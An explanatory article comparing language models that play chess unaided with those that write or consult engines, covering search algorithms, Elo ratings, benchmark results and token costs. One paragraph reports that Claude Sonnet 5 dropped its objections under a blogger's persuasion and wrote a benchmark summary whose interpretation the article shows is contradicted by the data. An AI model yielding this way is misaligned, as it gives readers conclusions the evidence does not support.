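# Language models that write and run their own chess engines, and what this means for tests of unaided reasoning

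## Chess engines, language models and the ways of combining them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chess players record their games in writing, so a model can play by receiving a written position and producing a written move. A chess engine is a program built only to choose chess moves. It generates the legal moves in a position, searches ahead through them, scores the positions it reaches and picks a move. Engines overtook the best human players in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. General-purpose language models that choose their own moves remain far weaker than engines.

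Many of these models can also write and run software. When asked for a chess move, such a model can answer directly, or it can write and run an engine and report the engine's move. An engine is one kind of solver, a program specialised for one kind of problem, and a model has the same choice when given a Sudoku or a timetable to solve. In unaided play, the model chooses each move itself by producing text, without running code or consulting another program. Does a model that writes a solver beat the same model playing unaided? If so, what can we learn from a score for unaided play about a model that will normally have access to a computer?

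### How a language model produces a move

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that with OpenAI's models, software turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the model produces new numbers a little at a time, and software turns those back into text. The model produces a chess move the same way it produces any other text. It may write a long chain of reasoning first, but nothing in the process enforces the rules of chess.

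The position must also be given as text, usually in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a single line that lists the pieces rank by rank and adds whose turn it is, which castling moves remain possible and a few other details. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models by giving them positions in FEN and requesting the strongest move in two notations. One is the notation of chess books, in which a knight moving to f3 is written Nf3. The other gives the start and target squares, as in g1f3. A reply counted as illegal if its move broke the rules or if the software could not extract a move from it.

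Other tests give the model more help. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) let the model request a picture of the board or a list of the legal moves before it moves. The model has ten conversational turns for each move and three attempts at each turn, and it loses the game if it runs out of either. The list doesn't show which moves are good, so the model still has to choose. But a model with the list has an easier task than one that must work out the legal moves from a line of FEN, so a reader comparing two unaided scores needs to know which set-up produced each.

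### Code execution, harnesses and coding agents

Code execution runs programs that the model writes and returns their output to it. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes one version, in which the model can write files and issue shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) inside a container isolated from other machines. The model decides whether a request calls for code, unless the user explicitly asks for it. A tester who enables code execution and requests a chess move therefore cannot assume that the model will write a program.

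The model still only produces text, so other software has to act on it. This software, called the harness, passes observations to the model, gives it tools, and checks and carries out its actions. In Bolin's account, the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop stops when the model replies with an ordinary message. A single task can take hundreds of rounds, so the harness also has to condense the prompt before it outgrows the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle at once.

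The meaning of "harness" varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it only for the loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software and configuration around the model. The broad sense suits chess better, since Kolasani and colleagues found that performance varied widely with the format of the prompt and the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together.

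A coding agent is a language model in a harness that lets it write, run, test and revise programs over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Acher and Jézéquel used both to build chess engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes a cycle of planning, using tools and reflecting on the results. Most importantly for chess, the agent can play its engine against an opponent, see it lose, and change the code.

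### The parts of an engine

Acher and Jézéquel estimate that a working engine typically has between 500 and 5,000 lines of code. Its most basic part is the board representation. The obvious choice is an eight-by-eight array with a code for the piece on each square. Faster engines use bitboards, which store one 64-bit number for each kind of piece, with a 1 for every square where such a piece stands. This lets the processor handle many squares in one operation.

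Move generation produces the list of legal moves. An engine commonly generates every move that fits how the pieces move, then discards those that would leave its own king in check. Castling, promotion and en passant (capturing a pawn that has just advanced two squares as though it had advanced one) each need their own code. Castling and en passant also depend on earlier moves, which an array of pieces does not record, so the board representation must store that information separately.

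The documentation of Stockfish, an open-source engine far stronger than any human, starts its explanation of search with minimax. The engine tries each of its moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on down to some depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). It scores the positions at that depth and works back to the current position, assuming that White always picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Most engines finish searching to depth 1 before starting on depth 2, and continue in this way so that they have a move ready whenever time runs out.

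The number of lines multiplies with every ply, so engines skip most of them. Alpha-beta search skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. Suppose an engine playing White has found a move that guarantees a score of +0.3. It then examines a second move, and the first Black reply it checks lowers the score to −1.0. The engine can drop the second move without checking Black's other replies, because Black can already hold White to −1.0 or lower. The final choice is as good as full minimax would have made. Stockfish goes much further and also prunes moves that look unpromising, without proof that they are. It discards more than 90% of moves, and its developers accept that it therefore misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

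Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead looks ahead by playing simulated games from the current position. It records the results and runs more simulations of the moves that have done best so far, while occasionally trying the others. Its simplest form needs only the rules of the game, because it can play random moves until a simulated game ends and then record who won.

Alpha-beta search usually cannot reach the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function, which scores a position without searching further. The simplest kind adds up material, with a pawn worth 1, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Better ones also account for where the pieces stand, how the pawns are arranged and whether the king is exposed, and Stockfish uses a small neural network. A material count can be badly wrong if the search stops halfway through an exchange, since a queen that has just taken a defended pawn looks like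 a gain of one point even though it can be recaptured. Engines deal with this through quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is calm.

In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) reduces chess improvement to analysing more moves, choosing better moves to analyse, or analysing them better. These correspond fairly closely to speed, search and evaluation. Carlini ran old and new engines on a 1996 desktop computer and a modern one, and attributed 720 of the 1,335 rating points gained over the period to better programming and the rest to better hardware. How well an engine is programmed therefore matters a great deal, even when the general design is common knowledge.

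### Checking an engine: perft and matches

Perft, short for performance test, checks move generation. The program plays out every legal sequence of moves to a fixed depth and counts them, and the programmer compares the total with published figures. Two sequences that reach the same position count separately, though people often speak of counting positions. OEIS's *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply* gives 20 sequences from the starting position after one ply, 400 after two, 8,902 after three, 197,281 after four and 4,865,609 after five. Mediocre Chess, a guide to engine programming, gives a routine of a few lines that returns 1 when no plies remain and otherwise makes each legal move, calls itself at one ply less, takes the move back and adds up the results.

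A wrong total also helps to find the fault. If an engine reports 399 at depth two, the programmer prints the number of replies after each first move and checks the move that shows 19 instead of 20. Shallow counts from the starting position don't test every rule. No en passant capture can happen before the fifth ply, no castling before the seventh and no promotion before the ninth, so an engine could match the first four counts with all three rules missing. Programmers therefore also use suites of other positions in FEN with known counts. Perft does not test whether the engine picks good moves.

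Chess engines can play each other through the Universal Chess Interface (UCI). *UCI (=universal chess interface)* specifies the plain text commands they exchange over standard input and output. The program running the match sends the position and a command to start calculating, and the engine sends back its best move in a form such as g1f3. Stockfish is a convenient opponent because it has a setting that limits its strength to a chosen rating. These ratings are approximate. Joost VandeVondele, who introduced the setting in 2019, tied it to one other engine's place on a public rating list and called that anchoring "a bit weak" in a note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019).

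### Elo ratings and their limits

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, defined so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Because a draw counts as half a point, a score of 0.76 over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

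Testers mostly use the formula to estimate a rating from game results. They play a new engine or a language model against opponents whose ratings they hold fixed, then find the rating at which the total expected score equals the total actual score. Kolasani and colleagues did this with a commercial engine set to various skill levels. Small samples give imprecise estimates. By the standard-error formula in Acher and Jézéquel, if a player scores 50% over 30 games, the 95% confidence interval is about 124 points either way, and narrowing it to 20 points either way would take more than 1,100 games. If a player wins every game, the estimated rating is infinite.

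The more serious limit is that the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. Someone therefore has to set the level by assigning a rating to one player or group as an anchor, and different pools have different anchors. Kolasani and colleagues took theirs from the website chess.com, where they describe a rating of about 758 as slightly above average. *ChessArena* (2025), another test of language models, puts the average human player on online platforms at roughly 1600. The difference between these figures is 842 points, which would predict an easy win for the higher-rated player even though both players are about average.

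A shared anchor would not fully fix this, because the rating gap between two players also depends on their thinking time and the openings they start from. Stockfish's developers note that top engines draw so often that even a convincing result, such as 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, gives only a small rating difference (about 60 points by the formula). The sound procedure is to have every player face the same opponents under the same conditions. Acher and Jézéquel did this by playing their engines against the same five opponents at one time control.

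### Five ways of dividing the work

Experiments differ in how much of the engine the model has to supply and in what chooses the moves during the game.

| Arrangement | What the model writes | What chooses each move |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided play | The move | The model |
| Legality checker only | Code that accepts or rejects a proposed move | The model, which must try again after an illegal move |
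| Rules for a supplied search | The rules as code, sometimes with an evaluation function | A search algorithm that the researchers provide |
| Whole engine | Rules, search and evaluation | The engine the model wrote |
| Somebody else's engine | Requests to that engine | The engine, or the model after reading its output |

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a function that checks whether a move is legal, after 78% of the model's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. The model revised the code in response to error reports from the game until the errors stopped. During play, the function tests each move the model proposes and sends rejected moves back with a warning. Chess took 64 rounds of revision, compared with an average of 14.5, which suggests that its rules are intricate to program. The checker does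 not improve the model's strategy, so any improvement in results comes from avoiding losses through illegal moves.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes more of the system and makes fewer of the decisions. From a description of a game and records of some games played with random moves, it writes a code world model, a program of the game's rules that a search algorithm can use to plan. The researchers' software checks this program against the recorded games. The model revises the code until its transition accuracy, the share of sampled moves whose results the program predicts correctly, reaches 100% or the budget runs out. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the researchers supply, then plays the game. The model can also write an evaluation function to speed up the search, but there is no correct answer to test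 one against, so Lehrach and colleagues generate several and keep the winner of a tournament.

A model that writes a whole engine is not given a search algorithm to start from. Acher and Jézéquel asked their coding agents for an engine in a given programming language and deliberately did not name any algorithm or data structure. The agents chose what to include, and the finished engines played without a language model. Engines written this way need to be checked for borrowed code, since a program that imports an existing chess library for its move generation is only partly the agent's work.

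A language model can also use an existing engine instead of writing one. *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to Lc0, a strong open-source neural-network engine. The model sends Lc0 a position and gets back the leading moves, each with a probability and an estimate of its value, which it can follow or ignore. If it always follows Lc0's advice, it plays at Lc0's strength. The paper focuses on tasks such as commentary and imitating human players, where an engine's best move is not the answer.

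Carlini's project falls between the last two. He had language models rewrite Stockfish to run on a computer with a 1995 processor. The first working port was rated about 2496 at one second per move, and further changes to the algorithm and its tuning raised that to 2846. The 350-point gain is a fair measure of what the later programming added, since most of the remaining strength was already in Stockfish.

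## How well language models play chess unaided

In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the top general-purpose language model on one public rating list. It was rated 2243 on the chess website Lichess's scale, roughly the level of a strong club player. Three years earlier, chat models regularly lost games by breaking the rules. In another 2026 test, however, the best model was rated only 1149. Tests of unaided play differ in what information the model gets before it moves, which opponents it plays and what happens after an illegal move.

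### Continuing a game record

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, was the first general-purpose model to play well. It is a completion model, which continues a text instead of answering in a conversation. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it a record of the game so far, in the usual format, and took its continuation as its move. The record's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves. Another early tester had it play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, found that 99.7% of about 8,000 moves were legal, and estimated its rating at about 1800.

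The model was predicting what a game record would contain, which is usually, but not always, a good move. When Carlini began with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model replied with the same bad king move, as people who play that opening often do. Carlini also constructed strange but legal sequences of moves that led to puzzle positions. The model solved only half as many puzzles after these sequences as it did when the same positions followed the moves of the real games. Its rating of 1800 therefore describes how well it plays when given a plausible game record.

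Chat models of the time did much worse. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put ChatGPT's strength at around 1000 with a suitable prompt. The blogger Dynomight thinks that turning the task of continuing a game into a conversation makes the moves much worse (cited in Willison, 2024, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*). Dynomight got better results from GPT-4o by changing the prompt extensively.

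In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin tested models against an easier opponent, a program that picks legal moves at random. In the early published results, each model played 30 games and none won any, even though the models could ask for a list of legal moves. Stockfish beat the same opponent every time, in 32 moves on average.

### Reasoning models and the contests of 2025

Reasoning models, which are further trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, did better. Kolasani and colleagues, including Saplin, developed the test into the LLM Chess benchmark and had 44 models each play 30 games against the random mover. The 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other 29 won 0.7%. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30.

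Some of the better models then played Komodo's Dragon engine. Its weakest setting corresponds to a chess.com rating of about 250, and each step up adds 125 points. The strongest of these models, o3 at low effort, reached a rating of about 758. By September 2025, Saplin was reporting that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. The benchmark's public ranking, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, now combines results from games against the random mover and Dragon into one estimate.

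In August 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind held the first chess contest of their Game Arena, with eight models. The part shown to the public was a knockout. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes matches of up to four games, with 2.5 points needed to win. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the knockout is an exhibition, and the ranking comes from a much larger set of games in which every model plays every other.

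Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) describes a ranking in which language models played from text alone, without tools or software to check their moves. Each pair played more than 40 matches. The exhibition winner, o3, had an estimated human rating of 1686, and the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4, had 1395. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings by February 2026.

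### Ratings in November 2026

The newest ratings are in *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. The model sees the position both in FEN and as a board drawn in text characters, along with the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It does not get a list of legal moves. After an illegal move it receives a warning and another try, and a second illegal move loses the game. Its opponents are other models and several programs with fixed ratings, including neural networks that imitate human players, an engine called Eubos rated 2357, and a program that plays random moves, rated 400.

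| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
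| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The order at the top is uncertain because Gemini 4 Carbon has played 13 games at medium effort, and its rating interval overlaps those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives rough FIDE (international chess federation) equivalents of 2132 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1763 for GPT-6 Astra. The site's author expects that against humans the models would perform below their ratings, because humans are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

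Reasoning usually makes a model much better at chess. GPT-5.4 is rated 1148 at high effort and 172 with reasoning turned off, and Claude Opus 4.5 is rated 1010 and 175. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which does no such reasoning, still ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol. A game with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct costs less than four cents, compared with at least $1.58 for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. Newer general-purpose models have not consistently improved at chess, and a model's strength in other subjects is a poor predictor of how well it plays.

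### One model, several ratings

Two other 2026 tests cover some of the same models. The first accompanies a chess-playing model called Queen. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave general-purpose models the current and earlier positions in FEN, again without a list of legal moves. They asked for a detailed analysis, a best move, the expected line of play, other promising moves and an evaluation. Each model played 32 games, four against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865, starting from two fixed openings.

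The second is *ChessBench* (2026), a report hosted at York University in Toronto that summarises results from a benchmark of the same name. The report is unrelated to Google DeepMind's ChessBench dataset. The blogger jonathan (2026) explains in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary after the blogger persuaded it to drop its initial objections. The ratings come from the benchmark, but the interpretation came from that exchange.

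Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 2178 on the Lichess Classical list and 2201 in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, but 1149 in ChessBench, where it is the best model. GPT-5.5 has a rating of 378 at high effort on the Lichess Classical list and 1119 in ChessBench. Gemini's rating is 1,029 points lower in ChessBench than on the Lichess list, while GPT-5.5's is 741 points higher, so a shift of the whole scale cannot explain both differences.

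The two tests give similar ratings for Gemini but different ones for the GPT-5.6 models. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071 in Bhaskar and colleagues' test and 1587 on the Lichess Classical list, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna is rated 1822 and 735. Luck over a few games is unlikely to explain Luna's gap. By the Elo formula, a player rated 735 would expect less than a hundredth of a point from four games against the weakest of the eight engines. To be rated 1822, Luna must have taken points from engines that a player rated 735 would almost never beat or draw with.

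The prompts are a plausible cause, since Bhaskar and colleagues required the model to write out candidate moves and the replies to them. No one has tested this directly with Luna, but Kolasani and colleagues found large effects of this kind with o4-mini at low effort. On their scale, 50% means as many wins as losses. The model scored 73.3% against a random mover when it had to request the board and the legal moves, and 96.7% against the same random mover when the prompt already contained them.

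### Illegal moves and weak moves

A model can lose by proposing an illegal move, often after losing track of where the pieces are, or by playing legal but bad moves. The share of losses from each cause has changed.

Most of the older chat models' losses came from illegal moves. GPT-4 is rated 6 on the Lichess Classical list, almost 400 points below a program that plays random legal moves. Weak play alone would hardly explain that gap. If 86.9% of GPT-4's first attempts are legal and each attempt is independent, it has only a 6% chance of playing 20 moves without an illegal attempt. Illegal moves also caused most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the first Kaggle contest, which is why Lou and colleagues had it write a legality checker.

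In LLM Chess, models without reasoning training lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow instructions, and checkmate accounted for only 2.8%. These figures exaggerate the importance of illegal moves, partly because the opponent moved at random and rarely punished a bad move, which left few other ways to lose. The failures also include replies in the wrong format and conversations that ran out of turns. When Kolasani and colleagues stopped letting models request a list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, which suggests that it depended on the list. But o4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, so its failures with the list available cannot all have come from not knowing the legal moves.

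The *ChessBench* report argues that losing track of the board is still the main problem and that it causes the low ratings. Its chief evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The 8% is oddly low, given that Claude Opus 4 made 95.2% of its moves legally at the first attempt on the Lichess Classical list, without reasoning or a list of legal moves. It is probably due at least partly to how ChessBench presents the position or parses the reply.

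The report's own rankings are also evidence against its argument. In the report, "coherence" is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence, 0.915, but its rating is 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rating, 1149, and the highest accuracy, the report's measure of move quality, even though its coherence is only 0.810.

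The Elo formula gives a rough limit on how many rating points Gemini could be losing to illegal moves. With a coherence of 0.810, at most 19% of its games can contain an illegal move. If it loses all of those games and scores 50% overall against opponents of its own rating, it must score 0.50/0.81, or 62%, in the rest, which corresponds to an advantage of about 83 points. If it would have done about as well in the lost games without the illegal moves, eliminating them would raise its rating from 1149 to about 1232, which would still leave most of the gap between it and a master.

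For the strongest models, weak legal moves now matter more than illegal ones. Bhaskar and colleagues gave models 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice was a mistake in 11% of positions, which is equivalent to four or five mistakes in a 40-move game. On the Lichess Classical list, only 0.3% of its first attempts were illegal. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the mistake rate was 13.2% and the illegal move rate was 1.3%. The prompts differ, but not enough to make illegal moves the more likely cause of a typical loss. Code that filters out illegal moves would therefore help these models much less than it would have helped GPT-4.

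### Puzzles

A chess puzzle presents one position, so the model does not have to keep track of a long game. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles and made illegal moves in 12.7%, while Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and made illegal moves in 46.4%. If each illegal move spoiled one puzzle, illegal moves caused about a quarter of GPT-4o's failures and half of Claude 3 Opus's. The remaining failures were legal but wrong moves, so GPT-4o's main difficulty was choosing a good move.

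Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions so that models cannot have seen the answers. A program plays six random moves for each side and lets Stockfish, at a randomly chosen strength, continue the game. Full-strength Stockfish then finds positions where the player missed the single best move. The program removes positions where that move is one of the most obvious captures. The model reads the position in FEN, can use up to a million tokens, and must give exactly the right move.

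In December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. Five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, each tried 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. Models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on the players' samples than on the full set, so those samples were somewhat harder. The two players who scored 75% were rated 2400 and 2035, while one rated 2265 scored 50%, so a score on this test does not correspond closely to playing strength. Epoch AI re-ran the models for a new version of the test in October 2026 and found broadly similar scores.

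Scores were much higher on Bhaskar and colleagues' tactical puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move avoided a mistake in 82.5% of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 81.9%. This measure accepts any move that is not a mistake, and the puzzles come from Lichess, so models may have seen them in training. Bhaskar and colleagues also checked the whole line of play that each model predicted. Only 66.9% of Gemini's lines and 65.1% of Sol's contained no mistake, so a good first move was often followed by a mistake later in the predicted line.

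### Models trained for chess

General-purpose models receive no training aimed mainly at chess. Some researchers fine-tune a finished language model for the game, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become a Chess Master* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, ChessLLM, which reached an Elo rating of 1788 against Stockfish when it could sample ten times for each move. A model limited to one answer has no second chance after a bad or illegal move.

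Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen by joining a general-purpose language model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a network of 240 million parameters from the chess engine Lc0. The Lc0 network represents the position as sets of numbers for the 64 squares. Additional layers let the language model use those numbers as it writes each token of its analysis. Queen then writes its move as text. It runs no search during the game.

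The researchers first trained the language model Queen on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or where the pieces would stand after several moves. Queen then learned the form of an explanation from 8,402 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of seven further rounds, Queen analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, a second language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and the researchers trained Queen to produce such explanations directly. Stockfish supplied a good move when all the candidates were mistakes, and the researchers used its evaluations to discard explanations with worse lines.

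Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over these rounds. Queen played the same eight engines as the general-purpose models and did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was rated 2201. With only 32 games, the exact figure is uncertain. The rating fell from 2539 to 2434 after one round before rising again, and some of that change may be chance.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives ratings of 2987 for the Lc0 network on its own and 514 for Queen's language model without the network. It concludes that removing the network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points, but that subtraction compares two stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from the version rated 1782, before the seven rounds, and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. They did not put the version without the network through those rounds,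 so nobody knows how much it would have improved.

Even the smaller drop, from 1782 to 514, is inexact, because 514 is probably the lowest rating this calculation can give. C1-4B, another language model trained for chess, also has a rating of 514 after losing all 32 of its games. The tactical puzzles are more informative. Without the Lc0 network, the share of first moves that avoided a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. When the researchers kept the network but left out the training on questions about the board, the share fell to 1.3%. The language model needed both the network's information about the position and training in how to use it.

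Queen does more than copy the network's preferred move. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a different move from the network 53.8% of the time. Choosing differently in such positions does little harm, however, and Queen's move was still among the network's top five in 85.3% of them. Its strength depends on an engine's knowledge even when it chooses a different move.

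Whether Queen plays unaided depends on whether the Lc0 network counts as part of the model. Queen writes its own moves, runs no code and sends no requests to an engine, so it plays unaided if the network is part of it. If the network is a separate program, Queen uses that program before every move. Bhaskar and colleagues treat the network as part of the model in their main comparison, which sets Queen against general-purpose models that have no engine network to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2201 is the relevant one for what a general-purpose model can do with a position in text. Queen's 2697 measures a language model with part of a chess engine built into it.

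## Why a search program should beat choosing moves as text

A chess game takes dozens of moves, so even a small error rate per move can spoil many games. If each of a model's moves is legal with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the probability of playing 40 moves without an illegal one is 0.99^40, or about 0.67, so about one game in three contains an illegal move. At 99.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the Lichess Classical list, the probability is 0.92. If a harness allows a second attempt at each move, and that attempt is as reliable as the first, a model that makes a legal move 99% of the time fails both attempts once in 10,000 moves and gets through 99.6% of its games.

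A second attempt doesn't prevent a legal but bad move, because the harness accepts it. At the 11% mistake rate that Bhaskar and colleagues measured, Gemini 3.1 Pro would play 40 moves without a mistake in about 1% of games.

An engine's errors follow a different pattern because its move generator runs the same code on every move. A fault in the en passant rule recurs whenever the same circumstances do, and a correct generator produces no illegal moves however long the game lasts. To find good moves among the legal ones, the engine looks ahead.

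### What look-ahead costs

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search six half-moves ahead ends in about 35^6, or 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta search gives the same result after examining far fewer positions.

A small tree in lecture slides by Reinefeld shows why the skipped positions cannot affect the result. White has two moves, A and B. Black has two replies to each, and White then has a choice of two moves after each reply, which makes eight final positions. White wants a high score and Black a low one.

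| White's move | Black's reply | Scores White can reach next | Value of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 9 and x (skipped) | At least 9 |
| B | B1 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| B | B2 | y and z (skipped) | Unknown |

The search begins with A1, after which White would choose the 5. It then looks at A2 and finds a 9. White could get at least 9 there, whatever x is, so Black would prefer A1, and move A is worth exactly 5. After B1, White can get no more than 4, so B is worth at most 4. Even if y and z were both 1,000, Black would answer with B1. White should therefore play A, whatever the values of x, y and z.

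The search examined five of the eight final positions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Michael Levin pointed out in 1961 that with b moves in every position and a depth of n, alpha-beta examines at least

b^⌈n/2⌉ + b^⌊n/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. For the small tree this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. For chess at six half-moves it gives 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749, or about 86,000. The best case takes roughly the square root of the work of a full search, so the same effort reaches about twice the depth.

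An engine gets all of this saving only if it always examines the best move first, but it has to search to find out which move is best. If it always starts with the worst moves, it saves nothing. Real engines fall in between, and their programmers put a lot of work into guessing which moves to try first. The engine in Hennecke's *Chess Engine Optimization in Python* (2025) sorts moves by how much material they win and how well they place the pieces. It also uses the results of its shallower searches to improve the order.

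A computer can get through the 86,000 positions quickly. OrbisChessEngine, a chess engine written in Julia, plays out the 4.9 million five-ply sequences from the starting position in 0.48 seconds, or about ten million positions a second, computing an evaluation as it goes. Python is much slower, mainly because, as Hennecke explains, it interprets the program each time it runs and has to keep track of the type of every value. According to its documentation, ChessMG, a move generator written in C++, generates 200 million moves a second and is roughly 50 times faster than generators in pure Python.

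The next table compares these speeds with the number of tokens needed to write the positions out. The assumed values are 40 tokens for a position in FEN, ten million positions a second for a compiled engine, and a fiftieth of that speed for a Python engine.

| Half-moves | Full search | Alpha-beta at best | Tokens for the alpha-beta positions | Compiled program | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
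| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 98,000 | 0.0002 s | 0.01 s |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 3.4 million | 0.009 s | 0.4 s |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million | 120 million | 0.3 s | 15 s |

At 100 tokens a second, a model would need more than nine hours to write out the six-ply search for a single move. Epoch AI's puzzle test allows a million tokens for each position, less than a third of what that search would take. These figures are rough, and a model could use fewer tokens by writing only moves and scores. But it would then have to track the board without writing it down, which is how illegal moves tend to arise.

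Written look-ahead also brings back the problem of accumulating errors. A model that gets 99.9% of positions right would still get about 86 of the 86,000 wrong. Minimax is sensitive to these errors because it picks the highest and lowest scores, and a badly wrong score is likely to be one of them.

A language model could still play well without search. Strong human players examine few positions, and Carlini notes that grandmasters analyse about as many moves as amateurs but choose more critical ones. Queen, with its built-in Lc0 network, reached 2697 without searching. A network that learns to recognise good moves well enough will beat a program with a crude evaluation function. The arithmetic supports only the narrower conclusion that each extra half-move of look-ahead takes a program little computation but soon becomes impractical in text.

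### A program written once

At ten tokens a line, an engine of 500 to 5,000 lines takes 5,000 to 50,000 tokens to write. Testing and revision take more, but the model does this work once and can then use the engine for every move of every game. Writing out a six-ply search for each of 40 moves would take about 137 million tokens, and the next game would take as many again. A fix to the engine also applies to all later moves, whereas a model that corrects a mistake in its written reasoning may repeat it ten moves later. For a single easy position, answering directly takes fewer tokens than writing an engine.

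*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, made the idea of having a language model write a program and leaving the calculation to a computer well known. The researchers gave a model a few worked examples with the reasoning written as Python code. The model then wrote code for a new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer. Gao and colleagues tested this method on 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, OpenAI's Codex model (which predates the coding agent of the same name) used the method and beat Google's much larger PaLM-540B, which reasoned in ordinary text, by 15 percentage points.

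Those scores are out of date, but the method is still used. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the emerging choice for calculations that have to be reliable, but adds that it only moves the difficulty. The interpreter calculates correctly, but the model must still turn the question into the right program. PAL needed a new program for each word problem, whereas one program is enough for chess because the rules never change.

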